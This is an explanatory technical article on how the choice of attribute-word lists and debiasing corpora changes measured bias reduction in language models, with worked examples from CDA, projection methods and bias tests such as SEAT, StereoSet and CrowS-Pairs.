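# How the choice of training corpus and attribute-word list changes measured bias reduction in language models

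## How bias in a language model is reduced and scored

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It learns these probabilities from a very large body of writing, called its pre-training corpus. If "nurse" appears more often with "she" than with "he" in the corpus, the model will usually reproduce the imbalance. Researchers use the term social bias for such systematic differences between men and women or between religious or racial groups. Since 2016 they have proposed many methods for reducing social bias in an already trained model, a process they call debiasing.

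Most of these methods need a list of words and a body of text. An *attribute word*, such as "she", "grandfather" or "mosque", signals membership of a social group. A *target word*, such as "nurse" or "salary", should be neutral between groups but may be associated with one. The *attribute list* is the attribute words a researcher gives the method, usually in pairs (he/she) or triples (synagogue/church/mosque). The *debiasing corpus* is the text that the method searches for those words or uses to train the model further. A *bias test* is a fixed set of words, sentences or questions with a scoring rule. Researchers run it on the model before and after debiasing, and the change in score is the measured bias reduction.

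The worked case below comes from *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021), which evaluates five debiasing methods on three bias tests. It uses old models such as BERT (2018), which fills in missing words, and GPT-2 (2019), which continues a text from left to right. BERT's base version has 110 million parameters, a small fraction of the number in a current model. These models represent each word or sentence as a vector, which in BERT's case is a row of 768 numbers. Several of the methods and one of the tests work directly on those vectors.

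### Where the list and the corpus enter each method

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) changes what the model learns from. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, gave an early formal statement. Take a data set $D$ of examples $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a text and $y$ its correct label, and an intervention $c$ that swaps each listed word for its partner. The augmented data set is

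$$D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x, y) \in D\}.$$

The altered copy keeps the original label, because the pronoun refers to the doctor in both "The doctor ran because he is late" and "The doctor ran because she is late." Plain language modelling has no labels, so the altered copy is added as more training text. In both cases, the sentences CDA altered and their originals together pair "doctor" with each pronoun equally often.

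In counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), the attribute list determines which sentences get an altered copy and which word in them changes. The corpus supplies the rest of each sentence, including the target words that CDA rebalances. If "welder" never occurs near a listed word in the corpus, CDA doesn't directly rebalance it. Swapping can also produce faulty sentences, since "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his".

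CDA methods also differ in whether they keep the original sentences. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, applied CDA to English Wikipedia in two ways. In one-sided CDA, they trained a public model further on only the altered copies. In two-sided CDA, they trained a model from scratch on both the originals and the copies, leaving any sentence without a listed word unchanged. One-sided CDA changed the scores more, but it sometimes overcorrected, so that professions correlated with gender in the opposite direction.

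Projection methods leave the training text alone and edit the vectors. SentenceDebias, which Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, introduced, starts from an attribute list: ten pairs for gender, from man/woman to John/Mary, and six triples for religion. It then searches a corpus for sentences that contain a listed word and builds a counterpart for each by swapping that word. The model turns both sentences into vectors. Because the two differ only in the attribute word, the difference between their vectors should carry group information and little else. Principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, then picks out the leading $k$ directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$. These form the bias subspace. For any new sentence with vector $h$, the method subtracts the part that lies in that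 subspace:

$$\hat{h} = h - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \langle h, v_j \rangle v_j.$$

With two dimensions instead of 768, a bias direction of $(1, 0)$ and a sentence vector of $(3, 4)$, what remains is $(0, 4)$.

Liang and colleagues subtract a mean from every vector before the component analysis, but their paper is unclear about which mean. In the text, it is the mean over all sentences of one group, but the algorithm listing appears to index it by sentence pair. The description above uses the pairwise mean because only that version preserves the constant offset between "he" sentences and "she" sentences, which the method is meant to find.

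SentenceDebias computes its difference vectors using both the attribute-word list and the corpus. Film reviews give differences between "his fans" and "her fans", and an encyclopaedia gives differences between "the king" and "the queen". Liang and colleagues drew on five sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit and the dialogue of a television comedy, because they hypothesized that all sentences share a single gender subspace and that estimating it well requires varied contexts.

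Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) finds the directions to remove by training classifiers. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) start with vectors labeled by group and train a linear classifier, a matrix $W$, to predict the label from the vector. They then project all the vectors onto the nullspace of $W$, the set of vectors $x$ for which $Wx = 0$, so that this classifier can no longer predict the label. Other directions usually still carry some information about the label, so the method trains a new classifier on the projected vectors and projects again, either for a set number of rounds or until no linear classifier does better than guessing. The product of the projections is the final debiasing matrix.

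Ravfogel and colleagues first tried this on single-word vectors, using 7,500 words each from male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral groups, sorted by their position along the line from "she" to "he". After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words had dropped from 100% to 49.3%. A small non-linear network still reached 85.0%, so the vectors still contained gender information. The method guarantees only that linear classifiers can't detect it.

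When INLP is applied to sentences, each sentence needs a label, which is assigned using the attribute list. Meade and colleagues labelled a Wikipedia sentence male if it contained a male word from the list, female if it contained a female word, and neither if it contained no gendered word. Their list has no first names, so "Mary finished the degree" would count as neither.

Two of the five methods in the survey, Dropout and Self-Debias, do not use a word list. Dropout is a training setting that switches off random parts of the network at each step. Webster and colleagues proposed increasing it during extra training, on the theory that this disrupts how the model learns associations between words. Self-Debias does not need a corpus. It puts a sentence before the text stating that what follows discriminates by gender, identifies which words become more probable, and lowers their probability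 when the model produces its actual output.

| Method | Role of the attribute list in Meade and colleagues | Role of English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| CDA | gives the words to swap | 10% of a dump, for further training |
| SentenceDebias | selects sentences and forms their counterparts | 2.5%, to estimate the bias subspace |
| INLP | labels sentences male, female or neither | 2.5%, sampled to 10,000 sentences per group |
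| Dropout | none | 10%, for further training |
| Self-Debias | none (a written prompt instead) | none |

Newer work uses the same ingredients, but often in a different form. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package for fairness research, implements SentenceDebias and requires the user to supply the list of word pairs. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied projection to ten models, among them Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and computed the bias direction from short phrases such as "He is" and "She is". They needed no debiasing corpus beyond these phrases. *BiasGym* (2025) uses no word pairs. Its correction vector is the average difference between the model's internal states on stereotyped paragraphs and on unbiased ones that another language model wrote. In the CDA variant of *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), a language model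 chooses the most natural replacement, but only from a list of candidates. For example, it may replace "young" with "senior" before "researcher".

### How the tests turn bias into a number

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which compares vectors. Each word goes into a bland template such as "This is ___", and the model turns the resulting sentence into a vector. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, measures how close two sentences are. Let $A$ and $B$ hold the sentences for two groups' attribute words, and $X$ and $Y$ those for two sets of target words, say career words and family words. For an attribute sentence $w$, define

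$$s(w, X, Y) = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} \cos(w, x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} \cos(w, y),$$

which is positive if $w$ sits closer to career than to family. The effect size is

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} s(a, X, Y) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} s(b, X, Y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in A \cup B}\, s(w, X, Y)}.$$

(May and colleagues call the group words "target concepts" and the career and family words "attributes". Meade and colleagues use the names the other way round, as here, and the number is the same.)

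Suppose "he" and "man" have $s$ values of 0.10 and 0.06, and "she" and "woman" have −0.02 and 0.02. The group means are 0.08 and 0, the standard deviation of the four values is about 0.045, and $d$ is about 1.8, a very strong association. Zero would mean no measured association. Since $d$ is a ratio, a method that halved all four values would leave it at 1.8. SEAT measures the gap between the groups relative to the spread of the values, so even a small gap can produce a large $d$. May and colleagues also warn that the test can detect bias but cannot show its absence.

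StereoSet works on probabilities instead. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, had American crowdworkers write 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion. In one of them the context is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", and the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). In a second format the options are whole follow-up sentences. The *stereotype score* is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype: six items out of ten would make 60. The *language modelling score* is the percentage of comparisons in which a sensible option beats the unrelated one, and a model that thinks "fish" a likely filler loses points there. Nadeem and colleagues merge the two into a single figure,

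$$\text{icat} = \text{lms} \times \frac{\min(\text{ss},\, 100 - \text{ss})}{50},$$

where lms is the language modelling score and ss the stereotype score. For a recent example, *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports a stereotype score of 77.97 and a language modelling score of 92.19 for Llama-3.1 on gender, with a self-debiasing method switched on. That gives 92.19 × 22.03 / 50, or 40.6 out of a possible 100.

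CrowS-Pairs (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) consists of 1,508 sentence pairs covering nine kinds of bias. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the words that name the group, as in "People who live in trailers are alcoholics" and "People who live in mansions are alcoholics". The score is again the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the more stereotyped version, but researchers have computed that preference in two ways. Nangia and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of the words that the sentences *share*, given the words that differ. They do this because "John" is a more common name than "Shaniqua", and comparing the two names directly would partly measure how common they are. Meade and colleagues compare the probabilities of the *differing* words ("trailers" against "mansions"), citing doubts about how well calibrated the original scoring is. On the 105 religion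 pairs, BERT scores 71.4 under the original method and 62.86 in Meade and colleagues' version, a gap of nine pairs without any debiasing.

The ideal stereotype score on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs is 50. A model that always favors the stereotype scores 100, and one that always favors the anti-stereotype scores 0, which is also biased. Debiasing can push the score too far below 50. SentenceDebias for religion lowered GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score from 62.86 to 35.24, which Meade and colleagues count as slightly worse because 35.24 is further from 50. A model can also score 50 without being indifferent on any single item, if it strongly favors the stereotype on half of the items and the anti-stereotype on the other half.

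A model that knows nothing about language and picks between the two versions at random will choose the stereotype about half of the time, so its expected stereotype score is 50, the ideal. This matters because a debiasing method that merely damages the model also pushes its score towards 50. The language modelling score is meant to detect such damage. Under Nadeem and colleagues' definition, an ideal model scores 100 on it and a random model scores only 50. However, a random model's score depends on how items are counted. Chand and colleagues pass an item if *either* sensible option beats the unrelated one, so a model with three random probabilities would pass two items in three, for a score of about 67.

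These tests are still in use, although they were built for older models. *DebiasRAG* (2026) uses all three, and *Debias It Yourself* (2026) includes StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs in its evaluation of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-27B.

### Five methods on one corpus

Meade and colleagues debiased BERT, GPT-2 and two relatives of BERT for gender, race and religion. They used English Wikipedia for every method that needed a corpus, and for each kind of bias they used the same word list across all methods that needed one. The gender list had 57 pairs, which Zhao and colleagues had published in 2018, and the race and religion lists had six triples each. SEAT has six gender tests, so the survey averages their absolute effect sizes. The results for BERT and gender were as follows.

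| BERT, gender | SEAT average (ideal 0) | StereoSet stereotype score (ideal 50) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | Language modelling score (ideal 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.620 | 60.28 | 57.25 | 84.17 |
| CDA | 0.722 | 59.61 | 56.11 | 83.08 |
| Dropout | 0.765 | 60.66 | 55.34 | 83.04 |
| INLP | 0.204 | 57.25 | 51.15 | 80.63 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 59.37 | 52.29 | 84.20 |
| Self-Debias | not applicable | 59.34 | 52.29 | 84.09 |

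With the same model, word list and corpus, CDA made BERT more biased on SEAT, raising the average from 0.620 to 0.722, but slightly less biased on StereoSet, lowering the score from 60.28 to 59.61. These results are consistent because SEAT compares sentence vectors, while StereoSet compares word probabilities, and CDA trains only the probabilities. INLP and SentenceDebias, which remove directions from the vectors, are the two methods that lowered the SEAT average.

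About two thirds of CDA's increase comes from one of the six SEAT tests, in which the effect size rose from 0.937 to 1.342. That test measures the association of men's and women's first names with words for mathematics and the arts, but the list's 57 pairs contain no first names. This omission may have contributed to the increase, though the survey did not test this.

Neither change is large. With three random seeds, CDA on BERT averaged 59.45 on StereoSet with a standard deviation of 0.16, so the drop from 60.28 is larger than variation between seeds would explain. This standard deviation does not measure sampling error in the test items, and Meade and colleagues report no repeated runs for SEAT.

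On GPT-2, CDA and dropout changed average SEAT scores by similar amounts. CDA raised the gender average from 0.113 to 0.480 and dropout raised it to 0.476, and the six individual tests agree to within about 0.03. CDA and dropout lowered the race average from 0.448 to 0.139 and 0.162, and the religion average from 0.376 to 0.138 and 0.134. Dropout uses no attribute list and swaps no words, but both methods involve 2,000 steps of further training on Wikipedia. The extra training therefore probably caused most of the change in SEAT scores, and the swapping rather little. A run on unaltered Wikipedia at the normal dropout setting would have tested this directly, but the survey does not include one. On StereoSet, the two methods gave different results for BERT. Dropout left the gender score almost unchanged at 60.27 over three seeds, so the swapping does seem to have contributed there.

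SentenceDebias lowered GPT-2's gender stereotype score from 62.65 to 56.05, the largest drop of any method on that model. It also more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 30.2 to 65.5. The stereotype score can't show how much of the drop came from reduced bias and how much from reduced competence. The rankings of methods also may not hold for later models. On Llama-3.1, *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* found that the earlier methods it tried were largely ineffective on StereoSet and made the score worse in some domains.

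The survey held the corpus and the word lists fixed, which made sense for comparing methods. All of these figures therefore come from one corpus and one list per kind of bias. They cannot show how CDA would have affected BERT with Reddit in place of Wikipedia, or with first names added to the 57 pairs.

Comparing two published results does not settle whether the word list and corpus matter. Liang and colleagues ran SentenceDebias on the base version of BERT with their ten gender pairs and five text sources, and the average SEAT score over six tests fell from 0.354 to 0.256. Meade and colleagues used the same model and tests, and the average fell from 0.620 to 0.434. The proportional reductions are close, at 28% and 30%, but the starting scores, which do not depend on the list or corpus, already differ by a factor of 1.75. Something else in the two set-ups must differ, perhaps how each extracts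 a sentence vector from BERT, and that difference may be masking an effect of the list or corpus.

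## How the attribute list limits what a method can change

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) can alter only sentences that contain a word on its attribute list. It looks for exact matches with the list, writes a copy of the sentence with each match swapped for its counterpart, and keeps or drops the original.

If the program keeps the original sentences along with the swapped copies, a simple pair such as man/woman ends up exactly balanced. Suppose "nurse" shares a sentence with "man" 20 times and with "woman" 80 times. The copies add 80 and 20, for a total of 100 each. A word missing from the list isn't corrected, and the copying can add to its imbalance. If "grandmother" is missing, "The nurse helped her grandmother" produces the copy "The nurse helped his grandmother", so "nurse" now occurs with "grandmother" twice instead of once.

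Most sentences contain no word from the attribute list. Lu and colleagues trained a small language model on 36,718 sentences from Wikipedia, and only about 7,579, roughly one in five, contained a gendered word.

### The standard lists applied by hand

Many studies reuse the same few lists. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, print the lists they took from Meade and colleagues. The printed gender list has 56 pairs (Meade and colleagues report 57), with 103 distinct words. The religion list has six triples, such as synagogue/church/mosque and rabbi/priest/imam, with 18 distinct words. The race list also has six triples, but they repeat words, so only ten are distinct: black, white, caucasian, african, asian, africa, america, europe, asia and china.

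The table below applies these lists mechanically to five invented sentences.

| Original | Copy | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Her boss thanked her. | His boss thanked his. (or: Him boss thanked him.) | "Her" has two counterparts, "him" and "his", and this sentence needs both. |
| Maria called her grandmother. | Maria called his grandmother. | The list has no first names and no "grandmother". |
| She is a Christian. | She is a Jewish. | The list has "jewish" and "jews" but no "jew". |
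| A black man from America wore a black coat. | A white man from Africa wore a white coat. | The coat changes colour, and "america" counts as a second racial group. |
| Alex said they were late. | (no copy) | Singular "they" has no entry, and neither does any non-binary term. |

Nine words on the gender list each appear in two pairs. For example, "guy" can become "gal" or "girl", and "lady" can become "gentleman" or "lord". Xie and Lukasiewicz's published algorithm has no rule for choosing between the two replacements.

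More seriously, the race list treats place names as racial terms. Two of its triples, africa/america/asia and africa/america/china, put "america" in the same position as "white" and "caucasian". A program that follows the list therefore finds two racial groups in a phrase about one Black American. When it changes a flight from Africa to a flight from America, it changes a place but not anyone's race.

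A longer list covers more gendered words but also introduces errors. Lu and colleagues' list includes grandfather/grandmother, but it also includes bachelor/spinster and masters/mistresses. Such pairs can garble degree titles. In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders (2024) ran a dictionary-based swapping program on short biographies, and it changed "Memory received her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" to "Memory received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". (Memory is the woman's first name, which the program left unchanged.) In another biography, the program changed Laura to Anthony and "her passion" to "his passion", but it left "teaching herself some Python" unchanged because its dictionary lacked "herself". The 56-pair list includes "herself" but not "bachelor".

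Some word pairs on the list are questionable even when the swapped text is grammatical. For example, Lu and colleagues pair "manager" with "manageress". Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) object in *It's All in the Name* that this swap treats "manager" as a male word, although it has become neutral over time. They also point out that "uterus" and "breastfeed" carry gender information but have no counterpart to swap in.

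### Weaker results for race and religion

Xie and Lukasiewicz applied CDA to Wikipedia and trained BERT and GPT-2 on the augmented text. Most of their methods keep the model's original parameters fixed and train a small number of added ones. Adapter tuning, their best method for gender, inserts small trainable layers. On BERT, it lowered the gender stereotype score from 57.25 to 51.68 on CrowS-Pairs and from 60.28 to 56.04 on StereoSet. For race, it lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 62.33 to 57.20 but raised the StereoSet score from 57.03 to 59.10. For religion, it raised the CrowS-Pairs score from 62.86 to 68.00.

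They tentatively suggest that the race and religion lists are the cause, since these are shorter and contain more words with several meanings. That is plausible, but their results don't isolate the effect of the lists. With the same six religion triples, prompt tuning, which trains a few extra input vectors, raised BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for religion from 62.86 to 83.05 but lowered GPT-2's from 62.86 to 58.29. A short list can't explain that difference by itself. Self-Debias, which needs no list, lowered BERT's score on the same test to 56.19. This fits their explanation, but Self-Debias also differs from CDA in almost every other respect. They don't report a run with the gender list cut to six pairs, which would have helped test the explanation.

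The number of entries in a list may also be a poor guide to how much text the list reaches. The December 2025 pipeline in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* measures how unevenly a corpus mentions different groups. For two groups, the measure is the larger group's share of the matches minus one half, so a value of 0.216 for gender in a 50-million-token corpus means that about 72% of the matches were male words. When the researchers added words to the gender list from most to least frequent, this value barely changed after the first 30. Common words supply most of the matches, and religion has no words as common as "he" and "she", so six religion triples probably reach a much smaller share of the relevant sentences than the six most common gender pairs would.

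### Repairs to word swapping

Lu and colleagues knew that plain swapping makes bad sentences, so they tested a grammatical version. It uses part-of-speech tags to turn the object "her" into "him" and the possessive "her" into "his". It also leaves a gendered word unchanged if the word refers to the same person as a proper noun, so that "Queen Elizabeth" doesn't become "King Elizabeth".

In the language model tested, an older kind of network than BERT, plain swapping reduced the measured link between gender and occupation by 85%, while the grammatical version reduced it by only 46%. The bias test favours a model trained on plain swaps, because the test compares phrases such as "He is a" with counterparts that the plain swap produces. The grammatical version also leaves more sentences unchanged, so the gap doesn't show that broken sentences are better training text.

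Hall Maudslay and colleagues noticed that the exemption for proper nouns can backfire. If a text introduces Tom and then says that he is a powerful executive, the copy keeps "he" because it refers to Tom. The training text then links "he" to "executive" twice.

To address this, they swapped names as well. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from US Social Security records and plotted each name by how often parents gave it to boys and to girls. A matching algorithm then found the set of pairs with the smallest total distance between paired names. The pairs need to be similar in both frequency and gender-specificity. Matching on frequency alone could pair Taylor, which is fairly neutral, with John. Matching on specificity alone could pair James with the much rarer Sybil, and "Sybil" would then appear mostly in contexts originally written about men. They used a separate name-recognition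 program to distinguish Mark the person from a mark on paper.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also stopped duplicating text. Their variant, counterfactual data substitution, gives each document a 50% chance of being swapped and replaces the original with the swapped version. When they trained word vectors on news text with both changes, the words that had been most biased clustered by gender 58% less. Adding the same 5,000 names to a projection method reduced the clustering by only 11%, so the longer list can't fully explain the larger reduction. The treated vectors still kept a good deal of gender information. With vectors trained on Wikipedia, a classifier could sort 88.9% of the formerly biased words by gender.

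Three or more groups need a different rule. If a program replaces each match at random, "The rabbi left the synagogue" can become "The priest left the mosque", which mixes two religions where the original had one. "The rabbi visited the church" can become "The imam visited the mosque", which loses the contrast between two. Xie and Lukasiewicz avoid both errors by reassigning whole groups. With $N$ groups on the list and $n$ of them in the sentence, there are

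$$\frac{N!}{(N-n)!}$$

ways to assign a different group to each one present. For the rabbi in the church, $N = 3$ and $n = 2$, which gives six assignments, one of which changes nothing. Exchanging Jewish and Christian words gives "The priest visited the synagogue". The algorithm samples two assignments per sentence. (As printed, it removes the assignment that changes nothing only when all three groups are present, although the accompanying text subtracts it in every case. Followed literally, it would sometimes add a plain duplicate.)

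These rules still depend on a hand-written list. Tokpo and Calders tried to learn the swap from a single pair, she/he. They collected BERT's vectors for every "she" and "he" in Wikipedia articles, trained a classifier to tell the two apart, and used it to pick out other gendered words. A second network converted each word's vector into one for the opposite gender, and the most frequent resulting word became the counterpart. They then swapped words using this automatic dictionary, used other models to find and replace words that looked out of place, and trained a text generator on the repaired sentence pairs.

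The automatic dictionary contains most of what a person would include, but it also pairs "beautiful" with "handsome" and "human" with "female". These pairs come from BERT's own associations, which the list is supposed to correct.

Tokpo and Calders also trained the generator with a hand-made dictionary to test how much the automatic one weakens bias reduction. They measured how much more often a classifier trained on the augmented text correctly recognised positive examples for one gender than for the other. On biographies, this gap was 0.133 without treatment, 0.057 with the automatic dictionary and 0.044 with the hand-made one. On toxic comments, it was 0.120 without treatment, 0.040 with the automatic dictionary and 0.005 with the hand-made one. They conclude that automating the dictionary makes little difference, and the biography results support this. The comment results support it less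 clearly, but the test set had only about 1,000 comments, so chance could account for much of the difference between the two dictionaries.

General-purpose language models can also write the altered sentence directly. Tokpo and Calders found that ChatGPT did this well but skipped some names, especially those of public figures. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was less reliable. When asked to replace Catholic with Muslim in a sentence about a man who converted from Orthodoxy to Roman Catholicism, it wrote that he converted from Islam to Islam.

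In Context-CDA, a more recent method, a larger model edits only sentences that a word list has already altered. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, first swap gender words in the usual way, then use Llama 3 to rephrase each result with more context. They use the model they want to debias to estimate how uncertain the meaning of each new sentence is, discard the most uncertain 30%, and train on the rest.

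Most of Context-CDA's benefit is in fluency. On BERT, ordinary CDA lowered StereoSet's language modelling score from 79.87 to 68.41, while Context-CDA kept it at 78.67. The stereotype scores were close, at 58.55 for CDA and 57.75 for Context-CDA, down from 59.95. Context-CDA can rephrase a clumsy sentence, but it does not swap gender in sentences that contain no listed word. Its filter removes uncertain sentences rather than biased ones, so it does not catch stereotypes that Llama 3 adds with the extra context.

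### What projection guarantees for words off the list

Projection methods use the list to find the directions they remove from a model's vectors. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved what this removal achieves for static word vectors, an older kind that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe produce these vectors by approximately factoring a table $M$ as $WC^\top$. Each entry $M_{w,x}$ records how strongly the words $w$ and $x$ occur together. The rows of $W$ are the word vectors, and the rows of $C$ are a second set, the context vectors.

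Let $S$ be a set of word pairs such as (man, woman). Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word $w$ unbiased with respect to $S$ if $M_{w,x} = M_{w,y}$ for every pair $(x, y)$ in $S$. Let $B$ be the space spanned by the differences $\vec{x} - \vec{y}$. By the theorem, if we subtract from every word vector outside $S$ its projection onto $B$, the table rebuilt from the new vectors is unbiased with respect to $S$.

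The proof is short. Each entry of the table is an inner product, $M_{w,x} = \langle \vec{w}, \vec{x}_c \rangle$, where $\vec{x}_c$ is the context vector of $x$. The two entries for a pair are therefore equal exactly when $\langle \vec{w}, \vec{x}_c - \vec{y}_c \rangle = 0$. If the factorisation is exact and preserves the geometry of the words, the context vectors are a fixed multiple $\lambda$ of the word vectors, and

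$$\vec{x}_c - \vec{y}_c = \lambda\,(\vec{x} - \vec{y}).$$

The two entries are then equal whenever the word's vector is at right angles to $\vec{x} - \vec{y}$, and the projection ensures this for every pair in $S$.

The result covers only those pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of policeman/policewoman: if its difference vector points in a different direction from man/woman's, removing the man/woman direction guarantees nothing about it. For example, if man minus woman is $(1, 0, 0)$, policeman minus policewoman is $(1, 1, 0)$, and a neutral word has the vector $(3, -3, 2)$, then the word's inner products with the two differences are 3 and 0. It is associated more with "man" than with "woman", but equally with the two police words. Projection changes its vector to $(0, -3, 2)$ and the inner products to 0 and −3, which removes the association with the listed pair but creates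 one with the unlisted pair. Real gender pairs tend to point in similar directions, so the usual outcome should be milder, but the theorem doesn't rule this one out. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this gap may explain why other researchers could still group words by gender after a projection based on a few pairs.

Adding pairs extends the guarantee, but each new pair can also add a dimension to $B$. The 56-pair gender list could therefore remove up to 56 dimensions from a 300-dimensional vector, along with anything else those dimensions encode. The definition also doesn't distinguish "nurse" from "queen", whose meaning includes being female, so the user needs another list of words to leave alone.

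The theorem doesn't apply to methods such as SentenceDebias, so it guarantees nothing even for the pairs they list. Its proof requires the whole span, but these methods keep only the few leading directions. They are also used on models like BERT, whose vectors change with context.

### Generating a list with a language model

One response to gaps in an attribute list is to build a better list. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, GPT-4.1 proposes the words and a person checks them. Each word must unambiguously name the group itself. It must not be a stereotype ("nurse" for women), a compound such as "male developer", or a proper name.

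For gender, the researchers ran the model 15 times and asked for 300 words per group each time. After removing duplicates, they had 1,154 female and 1,358 male words. They dropped words that never occurred in their corpus and kept the most frequent remaining words with their counterparts, which gave 324 pairs. One annotator from the team then cut these to 142 pairs.

A widely cited reference list has 222 word pairs, of which 171 passed the same check. The new list contains 96 of those 171 female words and 95 of the male words, or about 56%. This limited overlap is less concerning because the words the new list adds are more frequent in the corpus than the reference words it lacks. But this also ties the list to that corpus, since a collection of court records or fan fiction would have produced a different ranking and therefore a different list. Because the list excludes proper names, names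 such as Maria still don't change.

The check was necessary because GPT-4.1 had generated "European" as a word for Christians and "respected" as a word for old people. The annotator also removed manager/manageress. The remaining religion lists were still far longer than the standard six words per group, ranging from 18 words for Buddhism to 75 for Islam.

The lists differ so much in length that not every word can have a fixed counterpart, so the pipeline chooses each replacement from the other group's list. In its more careful version, a language model selects 80% of the replacements and the other 20% are random. The pipeline also skips sentences that look historical or political, because a swap would make them false. These precautions improve the text, but models trained on it did not consistently score better on bias tests.

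### Methods without an attribute list

Some methods don't use an attribute list. Self-Debias uses a written description of the bias instead, so the word "gender" replaces 56 word pairs. Whether that description covers grandmothers, or people who use "they", depends on what the model has learned to associate with it. Readers can see that "grandmother" is missing from a printed list, but they can't check what a prompt covers in the same way.

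Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, get the words from the model itself. Their method, HEIMAT, describes a person, for example a long-haul truck driver, and has the model complete a statement about the person's gender or race. It takes the five likeliest words and uses further prompts to collect their synonyms and opposites. It then builds sets of prompts that differ only in these words and trains the model to continue them all in the same way. If $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the model's predictions for the $n$ prompts in a set, training minimises

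$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_i \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j\right),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The sum is zero when all the predictions agree.

HEIMAT lowered BERT's overall CrowS-Pairs score from 60.48 to 51.86 without a fixed attribute list. Lan and colleagues contrast it with Auto-Debias, which generates its prompts automatically but still requires a list of demographic words and 5,000 common words. HEIMAT does need six templates, seven association prompts, and hobbies, adjectives and professions to fill the templates. Someone also has to name the type of bias. A group that the model rarely mentions may never appear among the top five words, and then it enters the training only if an association prompt brings it up.

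The choice of words still affects the result. With 20,000 prompts, the score was 51.86 using all of the generated words and 55.35 using a quarter of them. With 5,000 prompts and a quarter of the words, the score was 61.21, slightly worse than BERT before any debiasing.

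## How the debiasing corpus changes the result

The attribute list determines which words a method can swap or compare, while the debiasing corpus determines how often each of those words appears and in what context. The length of the training examples and the corpus's similarity to the model's pre-training corpus are easier to overlook. Any of these corpus features can change the measured bias reduction, even when the attribute list stays the same.

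### The list in effect

On paper, every pair in a list counts equally. In practice, a pair counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the corpus, and a pair that never occurs doesn't count at all. Suppose a list has four pairs, and two invented corpora each contain 1,000 sentences that match it:

| Pair | Sentences in an encyclopaedia | Sentences in a parenting forum |
|---|---|---|
| he/she | 900 | 500 |
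| king/queen | 100 | 0 |
| dad/mom | 0 | 500 |
| airman/airwoman | 0 | 0 |

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) on the encyclopaedia would produce 100 copies that swap kings and queens, and none that swap moms and dads. On the forum, it would produce 500 copies that swap moms and dads, and none that swap kings and queens. The pair airman/airwoman would have no effect in either case.

The counts matter for projection methods too. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the vectors of a sentence and its swapped counterpart for pair $i$, and let $n_i$ be the number of sentences with that pair. If $d_i$ is the same in every sentence, SentenceDebias finds the leading direction of the matrix

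$$\sum_i n_i\, d_i d_i^\top.$$

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the difference vectors are $(1, 0)$ for he/she, $(1, 1)$ for king/queen and $(1, -1)$ for dad/mom. The leading direction lies about 6 degrees from the he/she direction with the encyclopaedia, and about 32 degrees from it on the other side with the forum. Removing the leading direction leaves 11% of the he/she difference with the encyclopaedia and 53% with the forum. In a real model, $d_i$ also varies from sentence to sentence, so the result depends on the contexts as well as the counts.

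Real corpora differ considerably in these counts. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) compares two pre-training corpora. The BabyLM corpus contains about 100 million words of child-directed speech, children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and similar text. Competition organisers assembled it for training models on little data. The second corpus is a reconstruction of BERT's pre-training corpus, with about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia and self-published books.

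| Words for | Share of BabyLM corpus | Share of reconstructed BERT corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.07% | 1.83% |
| Women | 1.03% | 1.30% |
| Christians | 0.034% | 0.065% |
| Muslims | 0.007% | 0.028% |
| Jews | 0.008% | 0.007% |

At these rates, the BabyLM corpus contains about a million words for women but only about 7,000 for Muslims. The larger BERT corpus contains roughly 840,000 words for Muslims, so debiasing with the same religion list would affect over a hundred times as many of them.

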